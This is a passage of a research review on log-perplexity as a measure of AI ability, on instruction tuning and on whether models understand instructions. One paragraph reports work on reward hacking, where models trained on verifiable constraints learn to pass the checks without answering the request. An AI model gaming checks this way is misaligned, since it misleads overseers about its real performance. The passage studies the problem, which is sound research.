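Part of the explanation may be that the entropy of the code sets a floor on the loss. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports Pachocki's point that nobody knows where the floor is and that small improvements near it may bring large gains in ability. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about a quarter of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.3, and about half if it is 0.6.

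Because loss is averaged over tokens, a small change in it can also hide a big change in ability. Suppose only one token in a 1,000-token file depends on a hard calculation. A model that raises its probability for the correct result from 1% to 90% has gained an important skill, but its log-perplexity on the file falls by only 0.0045. Another model could achieve the same reduction by getting slightly better at guessing variable names, so two models with the same loss may be good at different things.

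This makes it hard to predict abilities from the scale. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. OpenAI linked groundbreaking mathematics to 0.76 only after observing it. It did make a prediction for 0.68 to 0.70, but didn't name a specific ability whose absence would prove the prediction wrong.

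The record also shows a sudden acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate.

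The steep part of the curve may partly reflect a backlog of research, rather than AI speeding up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, forum contributor gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. One of its founders described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If a backlog is part of the cause, the curve may flatten again. gw offers this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is certainly right.

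The measurement might also be wrong. *Don't Worry About the Vase* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came two years before the bend in the curve, so it could distort the comparison with GPT-4 but probably not the acceleration.

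### Ability gained after pretraining

The most damaging evidence against log-perplexity as a measure of ability comes from models that share a loss. Anthropic replied to OpenAI in December with its own loss curve and a comparison of several models on a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
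| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, though their loss is nearly the same. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps them solve problems but doesn't lower their log-perplexity, which depends only on how well the base model predicts existing text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

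GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. GPT-4.5 isn't a reasoning model, so the fairer comparison is with GPT-4o, which it beat by 10 points. Those two models had roughly the same kind of later training, and the one that compressed text better was more capable. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern Huang and colleagues found.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much ability grows without better compression. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the formula

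$$\text{score}\approx a-b\,(\text{log-perplexity of the base model})+c\,(\text{release date})$$

where the score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The value of $c$ was 6.9 points a year, meaning that of two models whose base models compress equally well, the one released a year later would be expected to score 6.9 points higher. The best public models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period, so ability at a fixed log-perplexity rose 52% as fast as the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

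If the formula is right, better pretraining therefore accounts for about half of the progress. The other half, which goes with the release date, covers everything besides the loss that improved over time, including reinforcement learning and perhaps training on stronger models' outputs. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the leading companies' unpublished models. But the study helps answer one objection to OpenAI's record, that newer models may have a lower loss on code simply because they train on more of it. For the public models, Ivanov measured loss on web pages and other text as well as on code, and the choice of text made little difference.

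Pachocki could accept nearly all of this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* treats reinforcement learning and the rest as ways of using what pretraining has produced. Raschka divides the work similarly: pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model get at it, and the harness lets the model apply it. Davidson and colleagues found that some base models did nearly as well as tuned ones once they received the right instruction vector, which supports this view for simple tasks. It is harder to say whether o3's long chains of reasoning were already in its base model. "Getting at" knowledge can mean almost anything, and the theory would be hard to refute if every later gain counted as the release of something latent.

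Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to oaoage, Anthropic said that developers could shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov estimates that freezing log-perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

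The 2026 acceleration points to the same gap between compression and ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no matching break in their trends. If loss determined ability, the trends in loss and in these indices should have changed at the same time. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens, so a model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at long tasks.

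### Whether compression explains the ability

Even the strong correlation among base models doesn't show that compression causes ability. Spending more on training usually produces a model that both predicts text better and answers more questions, so spending could explain the correlation. Ivanov gives an example of how a model could, in principle, have a terrible prediction score and still be capable. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its log-perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily good at everything else.

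For base models, though, the link between prediction and ability is more than a correlation. Pretraining adjusts the weights only to improve next-token prediction, so whatever a base model can do, it learned by learning to predict text. It is still unclear which improvements in prediction bring which abilities. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee a useful representation of an instruction. In Riveland and Pouget's networks, GPT-2's representations worked less well than a simple list of the instruction's words.

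Hector Zenil and colleagues object that this is the wrong kind of compression. The digits of π, for example, look random in every ordinary statistical test, so a program that looks for frequent strings can't shorten them, but a few lines of code can generate as many as anyone wants. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is called its Kolmogorov complexity. In *SuperARC* (2025), Zenil and colleagues argue that intelligence consists in finding such programs, whereas statistical compressors only match patterns. They tested language models on short sequences and judged that the models relied on memorisation. Their own method, which searches for programs that generate the sequences, did better.

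The contrast is fair to gzip but less so to language models. Nothing in the training objective restricts a network to counting strings, and when a rule generates the text, a network that implements the rule will have the lowest loss. Delétang and colleagues describe the theoretical limit, the Solomonoff predictor $S$, which combines the predictions of every program that can make them and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any data $x$ and any such program $q$ with a length of $\ell(q)$ bits,

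$$-\log_2 S(x)\le-\log_2 q(x)+\ell(q)$$

So the ideal predictor would compress the digits of π almost to nothing, because one of the programs it combines is the short one that generates them. Predicting well enough therefore includes the kind of compression that Zenil and colleagues want. But no computer can run the ideal predictor, and the theorem doesn't establish how close a real network comes to it.

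A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't work out the millionth digit of π in a single prediction. An agent built on the same model can write a short program to compute the digit and run it. Log-perplexity doesn't reflect this ability, because the model's loss on the digits stays the same whether or not the agent finds the program. The 2025 results on short sequences are weak evidence about such agents, or about models that have since produced new mathematics. François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills would also be hard to test with a measure that only scores predictions of existing text.

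## How a model performs a task it was not trained on

Language software traditionally needed a separate model for each task, such as translating or summarising, and the input didn't mention the task. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) included the task in the input by rewriting ten kinds of task so that each example had a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" and the context was the English text.

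One network then learned all ten tasks, which made it worse at some of them. Its translation score fell from 25.5 to 13.7 on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations. But its score rose from 15.6 to 34.7 on a test that asked for facts in a passage, such as who illustrated a book. The kinds of fact in that test were missing from the training data.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, described the general aim as learning $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task})$. They argued that nobody has to collect examples of each task, because people already name tasks and do them in text on the web. One page in their training data contains the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", followed by "translated to English" and then "Patented without government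 warranty". To predict the last four words well, a model has to translate the French, and the phrase "translated to English" identifies that task.

Their formal argument treats a translation example as one string containing the request, the English text and the French text. Ordinary supervised training counts the prediction errors on the French part only, while pretraining counts them on the whole string. A model that predicts every part as well as possible also predicts the French part as well as possible, so a perfect text predictor could do the task. Whether real training comes close to this is an empirical question.

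GPT-2 could partly perform tasks it was not trained on. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, as people do online before a short version, its summaries scored 21.4, compared with 15.0 without the hint. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, so the model was still bad at the task. It did better at translating from French, with a BLEU score of 11.5, even though the researchers had tried to remove all foreign-language pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of training text. The translation test wasn't zero-shot, because the prompt contained pairs of translated sentences.

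### What an instruction is worth in bits

The effect of a hint such as "TL;DR:" can be put in the same units as compression. Write $x$ for the input, $i$ for the instruction and $y$ for the right output. The instruction is worth

$$V=\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x,i)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

bits, the amount by which it shortens the code for the right output. Suppose the input is "Egypt" and the right output is "Cairo". Many words could follow "Egypt", so a model might give "Cairo" a probability of 0.02. With the instruction "Map a country to its capital city", the probability rises to 0.64. That is 32 times as high, and 32 is $2^5$, so the instruction is worth 5 bits. Encoding "Cairo" takes 5.64 bits without the instruction and 0.64 bits with it. If an instruction makes the right output less likely, $V$ is negative.

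The instruction also works for other countries. If it takes 40 bits to transmit and saves 5 bits per country, the savings make up for its length after eight countries. This assumes the model handles each country separately. If the earlier pairs stay in the model's context, it can infer the pattern from them, and the instruction saves fewer bits with each new country.

It helps to split the probability into two factors. Let $t$ stand for the task that the model might be doing. If the instruction affects the output only by identifying the task, then

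$$p(y\mid x,i)=\sum_t p(t\mid x,i)\;p(y\mid x,t)$$

The first factor is the probability the model gives to task $t$ given the instruction, and the second is how well it does that task. Suppose the model gets capitals right with probability 0.8 when it is doing that task, and no other task would make it output "Cairo". The 0.02 above is then 0.025 × 0.8, and the 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.8, so the instruction raised the probability of the right task from 0.025 to 0.8. Even a perfect instruction couldn't raise the probability of a correct answer above 0.8, because the remaining errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge of capitals.

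Real models don't necessarily contain a neat list of tasks, though the vectors that Davidson and colleagues extracted suggest something like one for simple tasks. The split is useful mainly because disagreements about what training on instructions does are usually about which factor it changes.

### Why a reader who knows more needs fewer words

"Translate this into English" is enough for someone who knows both languages. Someone who knows neither would also need a dictionary and a grammar. The theory of description length makes this exact. Let $C(t)$ be the length of the shortest program that does task $t$, and let $C(t\mid k)$ be the length of the shortest such program for a computer that already has the knowledge $k$. Apart from a small correction,

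$$C(t)\le C(k)+C(t\mid k)$$

So if the receiver already has most of the information needed for a difficult task in $k$, the sender can leave it out, and $C(t\mid k)$ may be only a few words long. The receiver still has to acquire that knowledge, but only once, as with the household robot's dictionary.

Once the receiver has the necessary skills, the sender only has to identify the right task. With an ideal code, identifying task $t$ takes $-\log_2 p(t)$ bits, where $p(t)$ is the probability the receiver gives to that task beforehand. The household robot's tasks all took the same number of bits because they were equally likely. Another receiver might give summarising a probability of 1/4 and copying out every third word a probability of 1/65,536, so the first request would take 2 bits and the second 16. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so no receiver can have short instructions for every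 task. If a receiver knows what people usually want, common requests need shorter instructions, but unusual ones need longer instructions.

This may be why a model that is good at a task can be bad at a variation of it. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tested small language models with instructions that departed from a familiar task in a well-defined way. An example would be asking for a wrong answer to a quiz question. The models often gave the standard correct answer anyway. The macaques that kept comparing patterns with the old 30% contrast made a similar mistake, but unlike the models, they could not be told that the rule had changed.

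### Instruction tuning and its first tests

As Hewitt, Liu and colleagues write in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), instruction tuning minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}-\log p_\theta(\text{response}_j\mid\text{instruction}_j)$$

over $k$ examples, where the instruction includes any input. This is the pretraining loss, except that only the tokens of the response count.

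Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) describe FLAN, an example of this procedure, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They started with a base model of 137 billion weights and 62 existing datasets, which they sorted into 12 types of task. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned an example into an instruction. Some templates reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of a judgement of one. They mixed the datasets, limiting the large ones, and updated the model's weights 30,000 times on batches of 8,192 tokens. The total was about 246 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the size of the pretraining corpus.

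To test FLAN on a type of task, "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" left every dataset of that type out of the tuning, and sometimes similar types as well, so each type needed a separately tuned model. For example, the model tested on whether one sentence follows from another had been tuned on no examples of that task or of judging paraphrases. With the best-performing wording for each dataset, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in its prompt. This comparison slightly favours FLAN, because choosing the best wording requires some labelled examples.

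Practice on many tasks might have produced the improvement even without the instructions. To test this, Wei and colleagues tuned other versions of the model on the same data, with either just a label such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]" or nothing to identify the task. They then gave all versions ordinary instructions for four types of task left out of the tuning. The average score was 55.2 after tuning with instructions, 46.6 with labels and 37.3 with neither. Tuning with instructions evidently taught the model something it could apply to new instructions.

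Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) published a similar model, T0, a month later in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They kept four types of task out of a single model's training and collected instructions from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to be inventive. In one template for spotting paraphrases, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether to merge two questions. T0 has 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but its median score across wordings equalled or beat GPT-3's score on 9 of 11 datasets, so the result didn't depend on picking the best wording.

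HellaSwag was one of the two exceptions. In this test, a model chooses the most likely ending for a passage, which is very close to what a base model does anyway. T0 got 33.65% right with instructions and 57.93% without them. An instruction that only repeats what the input already makes clear can evidently make a model less accurate.

The two studies had different results for small models. Wei and colleagues found that tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, while Sanh and colleagues found that it helped a model with 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their more varied instructions and a different kind of pretraining explain the difference, but neither group tested this. Size alone can't be the obstacle, since Hewitt and colleagues later worked with models of 7 billion weights that followed instructions reasonably well after tuning.

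In 2022, Super-NaturalInstructions extended the approach to more than 1,600 tasks with written definitions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, distinguish models built to generalise to unseen tasks, such as FLAN, T0 and the model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, from those built to generalise to unseen instructions. InstructGPT, also from 2022, belongs to the second group. OpenAI trained it on varied requests without dividing them into tasks, added reinforcement learning from human preferences, and tested it on new requests of the kind users make. According to *RAIN-Merging* (2026), even small versions got strong ratings from people. OpenAI's approach made InstructGPT more useful as a product, but the results are weaker evidence about new tasks because OpenAI had not kept whole types of task out of the training.

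### New ability or access to an old one

Instruction tuning could teach a model to do new tasks, or it could make the model better at recognising which of its existing skills an instruction calls for. The FLAN results help distinguish these possibilities because Wei and colleagues also tested the base model with worked examples in the prompt, which identify the task without changing the weights. Each of the three tasks below was left out of the tuning data for the model tested on it.

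| Task | Base model, no examples | Base model, five examples | Tuned model, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Is a film review positive? (% correct) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Does a statement follow from a text? (% correct) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

The base model could already translate and judge reviews. Five examples improved its scores almost exactly as much as tuning did, and five sentence pairs are too few to teach a model French. On the third task, examples didn't help, but tuning added about eight points. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, the tuned model scored 79.5, compared with 50.2 for the base model with examples. Tuning may have added some skill in these cases, or the examples may have been a poor way to identify the task.

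In 2023, the LIMA project got strong results by fine-tuning a language model on only about 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of instructions and responses. That is too few to teach a model cooking, tax law and the history of Belgium, so it must have learned about such subjects before fine-tuning.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a model on only the responses in the LIMA data, without the instructions. They then had a language model compare the trained model's answers with those of a model tuned on both instructions and responses. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The model trained on responses alone won 43.3%, and the base model won 2.4%. Nothing in this training connected responses with requests, so the base model must already have been able to connect them.

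A further test supports this. It gave models an instruction and two good responses, one of them written for a different instruction, and checked which response each model assigned the higher probability. The base model favored the right response 80.4% of the time and the tuned model 77.4%. The base model can evidently distinguish which answer fits, but it gives far more probability to text that isn't an answer.

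Training a language model on one narrow task can enable it to respond to other kinds of requests. After training on poems alone, a model won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests, and after training on maths problems alone it won 23.7%. The model trained on poems answered in prose when asked how US states got their names. But a model trained on chess games answered almost everything with chess moves.

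Hewitt and colleagues also wrote three rules by hand to adjust the base model's word probabilities without further training. The rules steadily raised the probability of ending the text, penalised repeated words, and changed the probability of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. With these rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons. But the researchers consider only one of the three answers shown in the paper really good.

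These win rates come from comparisons with a small model tuned on about 1,000 examples, which isn't a strong opponent. Developers also increasingly include instructions in pretraining data, which could explain the results. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiment with OLMo, whose developers hadn't deliberately included any, and its response-only version won 43.7% of comparisons. The evidence quite clearly favours access for basic instruction following, but it doesn't settle how models improve beyond that. Hewitt and colleagues note that larger tuning sets, with chains of reasoning that are probably rare on the web, tend to produce better models.

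A base model gives every possible text some probability, so in a trivial sense it can produce anything. A more demanding test of whether pretraining had already stored an ability is how much information the prompt must contain to get the result. If a 50-bit prompt produces a correct proof that would take 5,000 bits to write down, nearly all of the proof came from the model, but if the prompt has to contain the proof, none of it did. By this standard, FLAN's base model could translate French. A model that fails under every short prompt people can think of probably lacks the ability, though someone may still find a better prompt.

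### Which documents the answers come from

If pretraining supplies the ability, researchers should be able to find the documents responsible. Ruis and colleagues studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and found that they drew on documents showing the procedure when doing simple mathematics. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the year a certain library opened, and 40 questions that needed a calculation, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

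The direct method would be to retrain the model without a given document and see how the probability of its answer changed. With 5 million documents that is impossible, so the researchers estimated the effect. For a document $d$, the estimate has the form

$$I(d)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

Here $\nabla L(d)$ describes how the loss on the document changes with the model's weights, and $\nabla f$ describes how the log-probability of the answer changes with them. $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how sharply the overall training loss curves in each direction. A high score means that counting the document more heavily in training would have made the answer more likely. The researchers divided each score by the answer's information content, $-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})$, so that scores for long and short answers were comparable.

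They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, these documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the calculations. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The answers to many of the calculation steps appeared elsewhere among the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence.

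For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included one that gave the method as a formula or code. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line. Problems of the same type shared influential documents, and this overlap was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so the wording alone doesn't explain it.

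A model can thus plausibly do a calculation it has never seen by applying a method learned from other people's worked examples to the numbers in the question. But Ruis and colleagues could search only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. The researchers consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they found supports their view. They also chose types of calculation that the models already did well and ignored the effects of instruction tuning, so the study can't show how models handle a new kind of task.

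Changing the training data tests the value of procedures more directly. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on abstract, structured data with no facts about the world, and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the later training. Models can therefore learn at least some useful procedures separately from the facts those procedures apply to.

### Rewarding models for following instructions

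In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses and gets rewards for those that follow the instruction. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) divides an instruction into a task description and a set of constraints, and counts a response as following the instruction only if it meets every constraint. A program can check hard constraints such as a word limit, but a language model has to judge soft ones such as a friendly tone.

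Rewards become rarer as a request includes more constraints. If a model meets each constraint 70% of the time, independently of the others, about 17% of its responses meet every constraint in a request with five, and fewer than 3% do in a request with ten. A common training method has the model write a group of responses to the same instruction and compares their rewards. If all the responses fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that group. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) reduces this problem, partly by varying how much randomness the model uses, so that the responses differ more. It improved models with 2 and 3 billion weights, most on complicated instructions, but it works only for constraints that a program can check.

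Results elsewhere vary. *STAIF* (2026) calls the gains modest in Tulu 3, an early use of such rewards to train instruction following. Later systems turned each instruction into a checklist and combined a program's checks with a model's judgments. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports substantial gains on benchmarks that check constraints, but warns that a response can meet the constraints and still fail to answer the request. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from models getting better at passing the checks.

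Training a model to reason at length has sometimes made it worse at following instructions. *RAIN-Merging* describes a frequent tension between reasoning and following instructions. A possible reason is that a reward for the correct final answer doesn't penalise a model for ignoring a word limit while reaching it. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that having to follow instructions can also interfere with solving the problem.

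Reasoning doesn't seem to inherently make models worse at following instructions. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted 1,061 violations of instructions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 812 by OpenAI's o4-mini, but GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, did much better. Claude 4 Sonnet did well without extended reasoning. All of these models are at least a year old, and the comparison can't show which part of their training made the difference.

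## Whether models understand the instruction or recognise the task

If a language model is given "Map a country to its capital city" and "Egypt" and answers "Cairo", it may have understood the instruction. But its training text contained many lists of countries and capitals, so the word "capital" near a country's name might be enough to produce the answer. Changing the instruction to "Name a city in this country that is not its capital" helps distinguish these explanations, because the cues are nearly the same but "Cairo" is now wrong.

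In the sense that experiments can test, a system understands instructions to the extent that its behaviour changes when their meaning changes, including for unusual requests. A system recognises a task if it uses cues, such as a typical word or the layout of the input, to retrieve a task it knows, and then does that task even if the instruction asks for something else. The dispute is about $p(t\mid x,i)$, the probability that the model gives to task $t$ given the input $x$ and the instruction $i$. Suppose $i$ asks for task $t$, and $i'$ has similar cues but asks for task $t'$. Understanding then requires that, for the same input,

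$$p(t\mid x,i)\approx 1\quad\text{and}\quad p(t'\mid x,i')\approx 1$$

A system that only recognises tasks gives nearly the same probabilities in both cases. Real systems can do some of each.

Researchers can also remove the instruction. This is easier but proves less, because even a system that understands instructions perfectly can do the task without one if the input makes it obvious what the task is.

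### Misleading prompts

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick had models judge whether one statement follows from another. For example, "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" doesn't imply that such weapons have been found. In a sensible instruction, the words "Are we justified in saying" came before the second statement. Misleading instructions were questions about something else, and irrelevant ones were remarks on subjects such as making stock from fish flakes.

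With no examples, T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, got 78% right both with the sensible instruction and with "Is that grammatically correct?" All the statements were grammatical, so a model that followed the second instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%, the share of pairs whose correct label was "yes". T0++ still scored 72% when the instruction was replaced with a complaint about how annoying inflections are.

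These are striking examples rather than averages. Overall, T0++ was the only model in the study that did significantly better with sensible instructions than with any other kind. The choice of answer words also mattered. When the researchers trained an older model, ALBERT, on 32 examples with "yes" and "no" swapped, its median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points lower than with the normal answers. Changing the kind of instruction made much less difference.

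A model could also understand an instruction but not follow it. Webson and Pavlick doubt that the models ignored the prompts, because misleading text often had a different effect from irrelevant text. T0 was trained partly on judging whether two questions meant the same thing, so it probably recognised a pair of statements with a yes-or-no question as a familiar kind of task. Riveland and Pouget's best networks did worst when given one task's stimuli with another task's instruction, as one would expect if they used the instruction.

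### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave models accurate instructions but changed a rule that people normally take for granted. One of their 11 tasks was adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base. In base 9 there is no digit 9, so 18 is followed by 20, and 14 + 15 makes 30 instead of 29. Column-by-column addition works as usual, except that one carries at nine.

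To check whether the models understood the new rule, the researchers also asked them for the next number after a given one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Base | Next number | Sum, answered at once | Sum, with reasoning | Sum, with reasoning and 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
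| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but usually couldn't add in it. It added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. This suggests that its skill at addition depended partly on the forms of addition in its training data. But it did far better than chance in every base, so it hadn't just memorised sums in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

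This failure resembles goal neglect, in which people can repeat a rule correctly but don't follow it. In both cases, asking whether the agent knows the rule overestimates how well the agent follows it. People might also be slow and make mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues expect that people would manage with enough time, but they didn't test any people.

The scores are out of date, since a current agent can write a line of code that adds in any base, but later tests have found the same kind of error on harder problems. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues edited difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the edited problems and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Some of their errors came from applying the original method anyway, but the edited problems were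 also harder, so not all of the drop came from models recognising the original problems. The small models that gave standard answers to altered instructions in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* made a similar mistake.

*Comprehension Without Competence* attributes the gap between stating a principle and applying it to the architecture of language models. But models with broadly the same architecture have since produced new mathematics, which is hard to do without applying principles reliably. Better training and letting models reason for longer seem to have narrowed the gap a good deal.

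### Centaur and the missing instructions

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. The researchers added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained only the added weights on transcripts of 160 experiments. The transcripts contained the instructions, what each participant saw, and more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people. Training penalised only errors in predicting the choices.

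For participants who weren't in its training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments. These losses mean that the models gave people's actual choices an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64%, 56% and 57% respectively. Centaur's training data included a game about spaceships looking for treasure. When the game was changed to be about magic carpets, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than Llama, with a loss of 0.51 compared with 0.63.

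Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needed the instructions. They chose the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the text in three ways. In the first version, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did. In the second, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, whatever else the text contained. In the third, they kept only the sequence of choices.

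Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the order to output J. When given only the choices, it beat them on two tasks. It did significantly worse with every altered version than with the original text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

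The first two results are weaker evidence for this than they look. In one of the tasks, participants decide whether to plant trees in a garden, pressing I to accept a tree and J to reject it. A typical line of the record shows that the participant pressed J, got no points, and would have got 50 by accepting the tree. Anyone can work out from that line what J means without the instructions.

The order to output J has a different problem. Centaur predicts what a person did from a record that includes that person's earlier choices. If someone has pressed both keys for 20 rounds, the sensible prediction is that they will keep pressing both, even if the text begins with an order to press only J. Centaur could understand the order and still be right to disregard it. The first few choices would be a fairer test, before the record shows that the participant isn't obeying.

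The version with only the choices is harder to explain away, because it doesn't contain a task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu, reports a similar result. Centaur outperformed the specialised models without any task information, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when the choice history was missing. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can learn such habits from the choice history alone.

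Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated these tests more widely. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information from 27 experiments. They measured what was left as

$$R=\frac{\ln k-\text{loss after removal}}{\ln k-\text{loss with the full text}}$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $\ln k$ is the loss from guessing. For example, with two options $\ln k$ is 0.693. If the loss rises from 0.44 to 0.48 when the instructions disappear, $R$ is 0.213/0.253, or 0.84.

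The average $R$ without instructions was 0.84. When the researchers also replaced what participants saw and the points they won with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", $R$ fell to −0.12. With only the choices and a minimal list of options, it was −0.26. So a shortcut based on choices alone works for some experiments, including the two Xie and Zhu used for this test, but it doesn't explain these models' performance in general.

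But some values of $R$ are negative. A model that only lacked information could guess evenly and get an $R$ of zero. To score below zero, it has to be confidently wrong, probably because the altered text was unlike anything in its training. So some of the fall must come from the strange text rather than the missing information.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) has since shown that removing information can also mislead in the opposite direction. Xie simulated players who chose among four options with changing rewards. In one version, players chose according to the rewards they had received, apart from some random choices. A Llama model trained without the reward information still predicted these players well, with a loss of 0.475, compared with 0.392 for one given that information and 1.386 for guessing. Presumably, a player who keeps choosing the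 same option has been doing well with it, so the choices reveal something about the missing rewards.

Xie then gave the model that saw rewards a different player's rewards. Its loss rose by 0.194, while the loss of the rule that had generated the choices rose by 2.067. The players depended heavily on rewards even though the model that predicted them barely did. Similarly, people in Centaur's experiments may have relied on their instructions even if Centaur hardly needed them. Liu and Ding's narrower point still holds, because it is about what Centaur itself used.

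Centaur's developers had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's findings when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The closest thing to a reply is a later paper by many of the same people, now joined by Zhu, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It reports that Centaur predicted people better on tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against the idea that Centaur memorised particular experiments. But Centaur could have improved by learning general habits, such as how often people repeat a choice, so the result doesn't show whether it uses the instructions.

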